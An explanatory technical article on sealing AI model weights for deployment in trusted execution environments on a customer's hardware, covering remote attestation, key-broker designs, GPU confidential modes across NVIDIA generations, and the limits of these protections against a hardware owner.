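# Distributing sealed AI models to run in trusted execution environments on the recipient's hardware

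## What does it mean to distribute a sealed model?

A sealed model is an AI model that its developer encrypts and sends to someone else's computer, where only a hardware-protected area can decrypt and run it. The encryption hides the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training that hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights could run the model on any sufficiently powerful hardware. Sealing lets the recipient use the model without getting such a copy.

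### Between the API and open weights

Developers mostly release models in one of two other ways. One is through an API (application programming interface), where the weights stay on servers the developer controls, and users send inputs over the network and receive outputs. The developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, and patch or withdraw the model. For example, OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found the updated model excessively sycophantic and inclined to encourage self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

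Users give up some control and privacy when they access a model through an API. *OML* (2024), a proposal for models that run locally but stay under their owner's control, notes that an API provider can filter inputs, alter outputs, or swap the underlying model without asking the user. Every query also leaves the user's premises, which the law forbids for some data.

The alternative is to publish the weights for download. Users can then run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), and nobody else sees their queries. They can also switch off any safety filter shipped with the model, and fine-tuning can undo the safeguards trained into the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI had no way to reverse. That open-weight model had over 3 million monthly downloads when they wrote.

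Sealing a model is an attempt at a third arrangement, and the idea predates today's large models. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) proposed running a model on the client's machine so that the client's data never left it, while the provider kept the weights secret and still charged per query. *Confidential Deep Learning* (2019) posed the same problem for proprietary models on end-user devices. *Offline Model Guard* (2020) presented a solution for speech recognition in which the vendor sends the device an encrypted model and then a key, and the device can then work offline. NVIDIA now publishes a reference architecture for running sealed frontier models on a corporate customer's servers.

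A hospital might want a proprietary model to summarise patient records when it cannot send the records to an outside API and the developer will not hand over the weights. With a sealed model, the hospital buys a suitable server, the developer supplies an encrypted file, and the records stay in the building. The hospital may also get more predictable costs than with a metered API, which is one of NVIDIA's selling points. The developer gains a customer it could not otherwise have served. Unlike with open weights, the hospital cannot inspect the model and can fine-tune it only if the developer's software allows that.

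| | API | Open weights | Sealed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where readable weights exist | Developer's servers | Every downloader's machine | Developer's servers and protected memory on the recipient's machine |
| Who can read the inputs | Developer, unless it adds further protection | Recipient only | Recipient only, provided the sealed software sends nothing out |
| Changes the recipient can make | Those the API offers | Any | Those the sealed software offers |
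| Can the developer withdraw the model? | Yes | No | Only if the design makes continued use depend on the developer |
| What keeps the weights secret | Developer's own security | Nothing | Developer's own security and hardware in the recipient's hands |

NVIDIA, which sells the hardware, claims that an API protects the provider's intellectual property, open weights protect the customer's data, and confidential computing protects both. That claim depends on how secure the hardware is. Casper and colleagues call it unclear whether tying models to secure hardware can be practical, because the specialised equipment is a barrier, and they expect it to help safety in niche applications at best. But they were judging it as an intermediate stage before a full open release, and a developer selling to hospitals has a different purpose.

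### What runs inside the hospital's server

A model's weights are easy to protect while they sit encrypted on a disk, but to answer the hospital's question, the hardware has to multiply the input by the weights, and it needs both in readable form to do that. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on numbers while they stay encrypted, would avoid this, but Casper and colleagues put its practical limit at models with tens of millions of parameters. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, puts the largest current models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. So the weights have to become readable somewhere inside the hospital's machine.

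On an ordinary server, the hospital's administrators could then copy them, because the operating system can read any program's memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry body of chip makers, cloud companies and software developers, defines a TEE as an environment that provides assurance that outsiders cannot view or alter data in use, or alter the running code. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, explains that data stays encrypted in main memory, so an administrator who dumps the server's memory gets only ciphertext. The processor decrypts the data as it reads it in, works on it in isolation from other software, and encrypts it again before sending it back to memory.

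There are two kinds of TEE, enclaves and confidential virtual machines (CVMs). An enclave, as in Intel's SGX, isolates one application or part of one. When Hanzlik and colleagues built their prototype, SGX left an application about 90 MB of protected memory. A CVM, as in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, isolates a whole virtual computer with its own operating system. ANSSI attributes the move towards CVMs partly to enclaves' trouble with work that needs a lot of memory and their lack of support for GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in a large model. The hospital's server would therefore run a CVM connected to a GPU with its own protected mode.

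The developer is not on site, so it needs evidence of what the server is running before it releases the decryption key. That evidence starts with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the loaded software that changes if even one line of the code changes. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware puts the measurement into a report, along with details such as the processor model and firmware version, and signs the report with a secret key that the hardware vendor has certified. If someone in the hospital's IT department starts a modified CVM that writes the decrypted weights to disk, the measurement no longer matches the one the developer approved, and the developer's key service does not release the key.

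Attestation measurements mainly describe the software as it was at launch, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) warns that attestation will not detect an exploit that succeeds after launch.

The software that loads the model is usually not secret. ANSSI notes that a TEE has to start from unencrypted code and receives secrets only after the checks. This also suits the hospital, which worries that the sealed software might send out the patient records it reads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want every party to be able to audit the source code and confirm that the running program matches it.

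The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For the hospital's server, it includes the processor, the GPU, the firmware of both, the operating system inside the CVM and the software that runs the model. It excludes the server's main operating system, the hypervisor (the program that manages virtual machines) and the hospital's administrators. A serious bug in any TCB component can expose the weights. Because a CVM contains a full operating system, it has more code that could contain such a bug than a small enclave does.

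### The adversary owns the machine

Most confidential computing is sold for a different situation, in which a customer such as a hospital rents a machine from a cloud company and wants to hide its records from whoever operates that machine. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from an American non-profit research organisation, identifies the adversary in this setting as a malicious insider at the cloud provider or an attacker with privileged access to the infrastructure. Such a person normally works under an employer's supervision, in a building the employer guards. The Consortium's 2026 paper says that confidential computing does not cover all physical attacks and depends in part on the data centre's physical security.

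With a sealed model, the party the developer is guarding against controls the hardware's physical security. NVIDIA describes theft of the weights by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk for model providers. An owner can secretly open the case, attach probes, spend months on the work and buy a second server to practise on. The hospital probably has little reason to try, although one of its administrators might. A rival developer posing as a customer would have a strong reason, and so would a state. A cloud operator who breaks a TEE gets one customer's data, but every copy of a sealed model contains the same weights, so one successful recipient is enough to expose them.

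The Consortium's 2022 analysis includes the infrastructure's owner, and anyone else with physical access, among the parties a TEE may have to keep out. But the protection it describes is economic, in that attacks on a TEE should not be "economically or logically viable". Some basic physical attacks are in scope, such as reading out chilled memory chips or listening on the connections between components. Attacks that need long-term or invasive access are out of scope, though an owner has such access by default. The economic standard is also harder to meet when the TEE holds a frontier model, which may be worth far more than the cost of a laboratory to carry out the attack.

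ANSSI says that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks from what they defend against, and that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises anyone facing such an adversary to find a provider they trust or to use their own hardware under physical protection. This advice is sensible for a hospital protecting its records, but a developer distributing a sealed model cannot follow it because the model runs on the customer's hardware.

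The gap is widest for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that a study of weight security by RAND, an American policy research institute, strongly recommends confidential computing for such models, provided the TEE includes protections against physical attack. According to ANSSI, vendors do not include those protections in their security target. Another RAND publication, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats a contrary claim by Vaultody, a digital-asset custodian, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". ANSSI's paper is more reliable on this point because it describes the vendors' own exclusions and cites hardware attacks that have exposed secret keys.

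Protecting data from the hardware's owner is, in one sense, the older use of trusted execution environments. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, SGX was designed for digital rights management on desktop computers, where content must be protected from the computer's user, and cloud use came later.

### Secrecy, control of use and the power to end access

People often conflate three goals a developer might have for a sealed model: keeping the weights secret, controlling what the recipient does with the model, and being able to end access. Offering a model through an API achieves all three to a fair degree because the model runs on the developer's own hardware. A sealed model can achieve one of these goals without achieving another.

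The TEE is meant to keep the model secret. Hanzlik and colleagues define this goal precisely as "ML model secrecy", which means that a client can learn nothing from the local model that it couldn't learn by querying the same model through a server's API. If this holds, distributing the sealed model adds no new way to steal it, but existing methods still work, such as distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs). Their proof assumes that the hardware behaves as specified. They say that the SGX generation they built on should not be used in practice, because researchers had just broken it.

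Sealing a model can keep its weights secret without controlling how the recipient uses it. Suppose the hospital's contract covers only summarising records. If the sealed model answers any question, with no filter or limit on queries, the hospital could still rent it out to others. To prevent this, the developer includes software such as filters and usage counters in the measured code, so that the recipient cannot remove them. *Structured access* (2022) describes the aim as a model that sits on the user's hardware while the user has only a constrained interaction with it.

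Even then, the developer loses the ability it has with an API to monitor how the model is used. NVIDIA presents it as a benefit that the model provider sees neither inputs nor outputs, and for the hospital it is. But a developer worried about misuse will have nobody on its side who can notice a suspicious run of queries and close the account. Better hardware will not solve this, because the design choice that keeps the hospital's data private also prevents monitoring.

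If the hospital stops paying, the developer can refuse to issue further keys, but a server that already holds a key and needs no further contact can keep running the model. The hospital also controls the server's network connection, so it can block an instruction to shut down. *Structured access* mentions time-limited licences as a way to revoke access to local software, but says such methods are likely to be less secure than their cloud equivalents.

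Losing secrecy means losing the other two goals as well. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run the model without the filter, counter or expiry date that applied inside the TEE, and can pass the copy on. Casper and colleagues say that once a model is published, there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing existing copies, and the same is true of stolen models. A developer whose sealed model leaks cannot recall it and may not find out about the leak.

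## How do encrypted weights get opened on a recipient's machine?

The recipient gets the encrypted weights first. A service called the key broker then releases the decryption key once it has accepted the server's attestation evidence. NVIDIA describes this procedure in *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, a reference architecture, or blueprint for other companies to build from, that it last updated in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes one version, which runs on servers with AMD processors and eight NVIDIA GPUs and uses attestation and key-management software from Fortanix.

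NVIDIA's blueprint treats the data owner and the server operator as separate parties, but a hospital that runs a sealed model on its own server is both.

### Preparing the software and the weights

The developer builds the disk image that the hospital's CVM will start from. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the image should hold only the inference server (the program that loads the model and answers requests), an attestation client, GPU libraries, and a few start-up and health-check components. The image allows no remote login, so the hospital's administrators have no ordinary way into the CVM once it is running. The developer lists the image's measurements in the key broker's release policy.

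Pattern Labs and Anthropic want this software to be a generic loader that works with many models. It must not contain any of the developer's secrets, because anyone who has the image can reverse-engineer it. A generic loader also needs fewer updates, and so fewer new approvals.

The developer encrypts the weights separately. The encrypted files can be included in the image, kept on the hospital's storage, or downloaded after the CVM starts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a common method called envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first key. The CVM can hold the encrypted first key alongside the weights, while the second key stays with the key broker.

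Someone who copies the encrypted file from a disk or intercepts the download can't read it right away, but they can keep it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store encrypted weights until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. The recipient of a sealed model doesn't have to steal the file, because the developer delivers it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. Separate keys limit who can exploit a leak, but a thief still needs only one encrypted copy and its key to read the weights.

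### Starting the CVM

The hospital's administrators configure the server, switch the GPU into confidential mode and launch the image. The processor encrypts each CVM's memory with a separate temporary key so that the hypervisor can't read it, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains.

The processor also takes a launch measurement, which Edgeless Systems, a maker of confidential-computing software, describes as a hash of the CVM's memory at start-up. Measurement continues as the rest of the system loads. In Edgeless Systems' inference product, it extends to the root filesystem, which holds the installed programs. That filesystem is read-only and integrity-protected, so nobody can alter a program undetected after the system has measured it.

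None of this prevents the hospital from starting different software, but the hospital cannot make the processor report the approved measurements for it.

At start-up, the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and hardware blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). Without the signature check, a recipient could load firmware that copied the weights out of the GPU's memory. When the GPU's driver loads inside the CVM, the driver and the GPU agree on a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which keeps the key secret even if others can read the connection. They then use the key to encrypt the data they send each other.

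### Building the evidence

The CVM must now prove it is trustworthy to a key broker that cannot inspect the server directly. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the broker's verifier first sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The attestation client inside the CVM then collects evidence from the processor, the GPU and the guest software, all of it bound to that nonce.

The nonce stops replay attacks. Without it, the hospital could record a valid set of reports while running the approved image, then start a modified image the next day and send the recorded reports. The verifier rejects those reports because they contain the previous day's nonce. In NVIDIA's 2023 white paper on its H100 GPU, the nonce is at least 128 bits long, and NVIDIA's checking service stores each one for 24 hours to reject reuse.

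The verifier also needs to know that a real GPU produced the GPU's report. The white paper says that NVIDIA burns a unique private key, called the identity key, into fuses on each H100 during manufacturing and destroys every other copy. At each full reset, the GPU derives a separate attestation key and uses the identity key to sign a certificate for it. The GPU then signs the report, including the nonce, with the attestation key. A chain of certificates links the attestation key through the identity key to NVIDIA's certificate authority. A program imitating a GPU can't produce this chain because it has no fused key. The developer has to trust NVIDIA's claim that no other copies of the key survive.

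A genuine, fresh report is not enough to protect the model's key from the hospital's administrators, who control all network traffic outside the CVM. An administrator could run the approved image, forward its report to the broker, and attach their own public key to try to get the broker to encrypt the model's key to it. To prevent this, the CVM creates a temporary key pair in protected memory and puts the public half into the report. In the version Edgeless Systems describes, the processor's report contains a hash of the CVM's public key and the nonce, which ties the report to one encrypted connection. The processor signs the whole report, so substituting another key invalidates the signature.

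### What the key broker checks

The broker does two jobs, which NVIDIA's blueprint gives to separate components. A verifier examines the evidence, and a key management system (KMS) stores the keys and releases them if the verifier is satisfied. The main checks are these:

| What the verifier examines | What it compares this with | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and certificate chains | The hardware vendors' root certificates | Imitation chips and edited reports |
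| Revocation status | The vendors' current revocation data | Use of chips, drivers or firmware that a vendor has withdrawn |
| Nonce | The number just issued | Replay of an old report |
| Firmware and driver measurements | The vendor's reference values | Use of altered or unapproved firmware |
| Guest measurements | The developer's approved values | Modified serving software |
| Security settings | The developer's policy | Approved software running with protections switched off |

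NVIDIA supplies the reference values for the GPU through its Reference Integrity Manifest service, which, according to NVIDIA's licence terms, publishes the known-good states of firmware and drivers. The verifier looks up the entry for the GPU model and driver version, checks its signature, and compares the GPU's measurements with the reference values. A developer can run this comparison itself or leave it to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed pass or fail. According to the NVIDIA white paper, the verifier's owner can accept known mismatches. A pass therefore means that the evidence satisfied a policy, and the developer should know which mismatches that policy allows.

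Anyone who can add a measurement to the list of approved values can get a key for modified software, so it also matters who can edit the list. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns this job to a "key-release authority", which by default has no role in administering the server. The blueprint's version for Kubernetes, software that schedules programs across a group of servers, is looser. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for that version has the platform operator help to register the approved values. If the operator is also the recipient, the developer has to approve every entry itself.

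Checking revocation is harder on a server without an internet connection because the verifier relies on stored data, which may be out of date, according to the white paper. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires the check to fail when the stored data is missing or has expired. The expiry date therefore determines how long a revoked GPU or driver can keep passing the check on an offline server.

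The broker has to check the processor and the GPU together. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a CVM on the processor, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. If the broker checked only the processor, a genuine CVM could receive the key and pass the weights to a GPU with its protections off. Checking only the GPU could leave the weights readable in an ordinary virtual machine that sends them to the GPU. Fortanix says its software verifies the processor's report through services such as AMD's and Intel's and the GPU's through NVIDIA's, then issues one certificate covering both. The cloud provider Verda describes separate checks in its documentation, *Confidential compute*, so a customer there has to run both and combine the results.

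Binding both reports to one nonce proves that they are recent, but not that the two chips are in the same server. For that, the broker depends on the approved software in the CVM, which requests the GPU's report and sets up the encrypted connection to the GPU.

### Releasing the key and loading the model

Once the evidence passes, the broker can send the key. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the CVM sends the encrypted first key to the broker. The broker decrypts it with the second key, encrypts it again with the public key from the attestation report, and returns it. Only the CVM has the matching private key, so neither the hospital's network equipment, which carries the message, nor a second server that intercepts it can decrypt the key.

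The CVM then decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them over the encrypted connection to the GPU. The GPU's confidential mode is supposed to prevent the hospital from accessing the weights while the model runs. Nertney and Mandakolathur say programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds. The inference server then starts accepting requests from the hospital's staff.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the broker so that the developer can trace illicit requests. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs to decrypt the weights, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in the broker has only brief periods to exploit it.

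### Where the key broker should sit

NVIDIA differs most from Pattern Labs and Anthropic on who hosts the broker. NVIDIA says in its *Conclusion* that the model provider controls the keys, but in its key-release flow the developer uploads them to an "on-prem KMS". The keys are therefore on the recipient's premises before any server has passed attestation.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key management service (KMS): a cloud company's key service, the developer's own machine, and a TEE alongside the model. They warn that if anyone except the model's owner controls the KMS, and only software policies protect it, the owner can no longer be sure the weights are confidential, because the party hosting the KMS could bypass the policy and decrypt them. In NVIDIA's Fortanix version, the developer controls the key policy and the customer controls the infrastructure. By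 Pattern Labs and Anthropic's stricter standard, this division is not enough, since a customer with full control of the KMS machine, such as a hospital, could ignore the developer's policy and read the keys.

An on-premises KMS therefore needs its own hardware protection. It could use a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys without revealing them, which NVIDIA's blueprint mentions as part of the key-release system. It could also run inside a TEE, so that the encryption key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's guidance on weight security as effectively requiring this for the models whose theft would be most dangerous. But they add that it is hard to build, because some CVM-based systems lack the persistent storage that a KMS needs. If the TEE is in the hospital's server, the key and the weights depend on the same hardware, so breaking that hardware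 could expose both.

If the developer runs the broker on its own machine, it doesn't have to give the hospital the keys in advance. But the developer must build a secure KMS and verify attestation reports correctly, which the paper calls a challenging engineering task. The hospital must also allow a network connection whenever the CVM needs a key. If the hospital can allow that connection, this looks like the stronger design. It also lets the developer approve or refuse each start of the model, which matters if the developer later wants to end access.

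### What happens if the recipient changes one line

Suppose the inference server rejects documents above a certain length, and an engineer at the hospital wants to summarise longer patient files. She manages to open the image, raises the limit in one line of the server's code, and rebuilds the image without changing the weights.

The modified CVM starts normally. Its processor and GPU are genuine, their firmware is current, and the attestation client answers the nonce correctly. But the changed line has altered the program file, and with it the measurement of the disk image, so the processor signs a report containing the new measurement. The verifier finds no match in the developer's list, the KMS doesn't release the key, and the running server can't decrypt the weights. In NVIDIA's acceptance tests for this case, the CVM must not receive the key, and the operator should see a denial that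 identifies the measurement at fault.

The broker cannot detect that her change was harmless, because a hash shows only that something changed, not what the change does. One altered line could also have copied the weights to an outside disk. The legitimate way to get the change is to ask the developer for it. Under NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control*, the developer's side captures and approves the new measurements before a production key is released.

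A recipient could start the approved image unmodified but in debug mode, which lets an operator inspect a running TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the TEE too. The key release policy therefore has to reject debug mode explicitly.

An attacker could also start an older image that the developer once approved but later found to have a security flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack, and the defence is to remove the old image's measurements from the policy. On its change-control page, NVIDIA advises keeping old measurements when the guest image changes, so that an operator can undo a bad update. That is reasonable for routine updates, but after a security fix the developer has to withdraw the old measurements, even though this leaves the hospital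 with no earlier version to fall back on.

Recipients can also lose access without changing anything. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatched measurement. NVIDIA can also revoke a driver version, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells affected users to switch to an unrevoked one. A new driver changes the attestation evidence, so the developer may have to approve it before the model will start again. A hospital that uses the model every day would want to agree on that approval with the developer in advance.

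### What a valid report does not show

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved inference server has a bug that leaks weights, every report will still match and the broker will release the key. NVIDIA's threat model lists vulnerable inference code as something its design does not protect against.

A recipient like the hospital is also well placed to exploit such a bug, because it chooses every input to the model and controls every network connection the CVM uses. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an error in the code that parses inputs could let an attacker run their own program inside the enclave. The host could also pose as an outside server and send malformed replies to the CVM's network software. The image may include an operating system kernel and large libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of them could also let an attacker run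 a program inside the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing every component the model doesn't need and auditing the rest.

An attacker can also corrupt the image before the developer approves it. Malware on the build machine would get into the image, and the developer would then add the infected version's measurement to its own list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that build tools for Intel's SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them.

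The hospital also has to trust the developer. A matching measurement shows that the hospital is running what the developer approved, but that could include software that records patient data. NVIDIA's threat model excludes both a malicious image from the model provider and an application that logs what users send. NVIDIA says the parties normally don't need to review each other's source code, although deployments that need high assurance may call for it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the CVM image as encrypted, which would make it harder for the hospital to inspect.

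Pattern Labs and Anthropic first suggest a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file, so that every party can check the finished program against its source code. The hospital could compile the code itself and compare the result with the developer's image. Where that isn't possible, specialists can analyse the finished program against the source, or both sides can use a loader that a third party has built and checked. NVIDIA's design also lets the hospital restrict where the CVM may send data, but the CVM still needs an encrypted connection to the key broker. If the developer runs the broker, dishonest software could send records through that connection.

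A valid report also contains no evidence about the room the server is in. The same signed values can come from a locked data centre or from a laboratory bench with probes attached to the board. NVIDIA's documents differ on how much of this risk the hardware covers. Nertney and Mandakolathur include basic physical attacks in scope and exclude sophisticated ones, while the reference architecture's threat model excludes physical attacks without distinguishing between the two. If an owner can extract an attestation key from a genuine chip, they can sign reports for an environment that doesn't exist, and those signatures will pass the broker's checks.

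## What does a GPU's confidential mode protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Once the key broker releases the key, the hospital's CVM decrypts the weights in its own memory and sends them to the GPU. Confidential mode encrypts this traffic between the processor and the GPU. On newer hardware, it also encrypts the data that GPUs in the same server exchange while running the model. The weights are very probably in plaintext in the GPU's own memory, where they are protected by access rules and the difficulty of probing inside a chip package.

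### From the processor to the GPU

The weights are encrypted in the server's main memory, in the CVM's private memory, which neither the GPU nor the hospital's administrators can read. To send them to the GPU, the GPU's driver, which runs inside the CVM, encrypts them with a key it shares with the GPU. The driver puts the result in a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that both the GPU and the administrators can read. The GPU then fetches the data over PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its add-in cards, and decrypts it.

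Nertney and Mandakolathur say the encryption is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. It attaches a tag to each message, and the tag won't match if anyone alters the message in transit. Both ends also count the messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone resends it.

A GPU's confidential mode encrypts traffic on the PCIe connection, so a device recording that traffic would collect ciphertext. Without encryption, an attacker could use the recording to steal a model. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a paper on disguising models in GPU memory, describes an earlier attack called Hermes that rebuilt neural networks exactly from PCIe traffic alone.

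Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, can work without the bounce buffer. If the processor, GPU, firmware and driver all support it, the hardware encrypts data on the PCIe link. This is faster than using the bounce buffer, and the weights remain encrypted on the link in both cases.

### Inside the GPU's memory

A data-centre GPU keeps the weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Confidential mode reserves part of this memory as a "compute protected region". *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, gives the most detailed independent account of that region. It is a later version of the *Demystified* paper and was presented at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems.

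A firewall in the GPU blocks the server's operating system from reading the protected region of GPU memory over PCIe. A GPU program that uses the region can't access memory outside it, and data leaves only through copy engines that encrypt it. A bug in the inference software therefore can't simply write the weights to unprotected GPU memory. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health information. Before a reset makes the memory visible again, the GPU deletes its session keys and wipes the contents.

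Confidential mode also switches off performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption but leaves the counters on. The key-release policy should reject both this mode and debug mode.

Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall by reading every address in the H100's 16 MB block of control registers, which are used to configure the chip and check its status. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, 0.02% did (1,042 locations). NVIDIA doesn't publish what those registers do, so the researchers couldn't tell whether any of them is dangerous to expose. They asked NVIDIA to explain why each one has to stay readable.

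None of these measures encrypts the weights while they are in HBM. Gu and colleagues say that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to process them. Jain and colleagues also say that HBM is access-controlled and unencrypted, but they cite the earlier version of Gu and colleagues' paper, so this is not independent confirmation. They add that encrypting every memory access would be too slow, but they don't measure the slowdown. HBM bandwidth is certainly high, at about 22 terabytes per second for each GPU in Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, according to VentureBeat.

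*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) contradicts them, stating that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. But GPU memory is missing from its list of what the mode encrypts, which names copies over PCIe, the links between GPUs, and the channel that carries commands to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid also say that they audited no security property, so their statement is weak evidence.

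NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell does not say plainly whether HBM is encrypted. One passage mentions keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could refer to HBM itself or to data on its way there. Another describes the GPU decrypting data as it enters protected memory and then processing it. The paper's stated goal for physical attacks covers devices that tap PCIe or DDR (the CPU's memory) but does not mention HBM.

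It is also unclear whether Rubin encrypts data in HBM. NVIDIA's product page says the Rubin system "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could describe either encryption or access control. StorageReview reports that data is encrypted in transit on every bus in the system, but that doesn't establish whether data at rest in HBM is encrypted. A developer should assume that the weights are in plaintext in HBM on all three generations until NVIDIA specifies otherwise.

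Plaintext in HBM is still much harder to reach than plaintext in ordinary memory modules, which plug into sockets and have exposed connections. An attacker would have to open the GPU's package and probe the connections inside. Gu and colleagues put this attack outside the threat model and say it would be technically difficult and would probably destroy the chip.

The risk of ruining a GPU deters a data-centre technician more than it deters an owner, who could ruin several while practising and then load the encrypted model on another. But the attack would have to work on a running GPU that had already passed attestation, because the weights aren't there before then. A developer that runs the key broker would also see an unusual series of restarts.

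### Between GPUs

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a model with 400 billion weights, stored at one byte each, needs at least five H100s. Anyone sealing a frontier model therefore has to consider NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs.

On Hopper, NVLink traffic is in plaintext even in confidential mode. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a configuration in which one CVM controls all eight GPUs in a server, and traffic is encrypted between the processor and the GPUs but not between GPUs. Each GPU ordinarily receives its share of the weights over PCIe, and NVLink carries mainly intermediate results, but software could also copy weights between GPUs over NVLink. The intermediate results depend on the weights, so an owner who recorded enough of them might learn something about the model. This is a good reason to avoid Hopper for a sealed model that needs several GPUs.

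According to NVIDIA, Blackwell also encrypts NVLink traffic between up to eight GPUs. The rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected area to 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin (NVL72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or directly on the link | Encrypted, according to StorageReview |
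| NVLink between GPUs | Plaintext | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Weights in HBM | Access-controlled plaintext, according to Gu and colleagues | Probably access-controlled plaintext | "Protected", by a method NVIDIA's product page does not specify |
| GPUs in one protected area | Up to 8 | Up to 8 | 72 |

The protection covers only that area. Jain and colleagues note that a single machine without confidential mode breaks the protection for the whole group, and that the network between racks lies outside the protected area. A recipient running a model across several racks would need software that separately encrypts the traffic between them.

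### What the independent analysis could check

Most of what the public knows about confidential mode comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues tried to check this information independently, using a server with AMD processors and H100 GPUs. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the CVM and the GPU, and swapped in altered libraries to observe the closed-source software indirectly. They compared the results with NVIDIA's patents, which give more technical detail than its white papers. Their server didn't support confidential mode across several GPUs, so they tested one GPU at a time and did not examine NVLink.

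Researchers found six paths by which data crosses PCIe. One carries commands from the driver to the GPU's system processor, which manages the chip. The contents of those commands are encrypted, but much of the information used to queue them is not. Someone who controls the server can see where each command sits in memory, its sequence number, and which command comes next. The researchers confirmed this by reading the queue from the hypervisor.

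This lets the server's owner follow what the GPU is doing. The owner could also alter the queue's pointers to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, which Gu and colleagues say may partly undermine the integrity of the computation. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well.

The other leaks they found are smaller:

- Large memory transfers on the management path take measurably longer than small ones, so their timing may reveal their size.
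- A pointer shows when the GPU has logged a memory fault, but faults are rare enough that Gu and colleagues rate the risk as low.
- Some of the queues that start work on the GPU are unprotected. An attacker might use them to point the GPU at malicious commands, although the GPU's signature check may still reject these.
- Commands to erase memory are signed but readable, and an attacker could tamper with the signal that reports the erasure as finished.

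None of these findings exposed a model's weights. Leaks of activity are less serious for a sealed model than in a rented cloud, because the hospital chose the inputs and already knows when the model is running. The possible tampering is a bigger concern, since the hardware's owner has unlimited time to look for a sequence of skipped or repeated commands that does damage. Gu and colleagues reported all the findings to NVIDIA's security team.

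The weights take the sixth path, which is managed by closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA collect the encryption keys for this path but could not trace what it did with them, so they recorded the path's security as unknown. They call their description of how the weights cross PCIe "reasoned speculation".

Asad and Grunseid's benchmark fills a little of this gap. They copied 8.25 GiB from a Blackwell GPU to the processor and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the CVM's decryption routine, in pieces of about half a megabyte. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts bulk copies out of the GPU. The count didn't cover copies into the GPU, the direction the weights travel, though these are presumably encrypted too.

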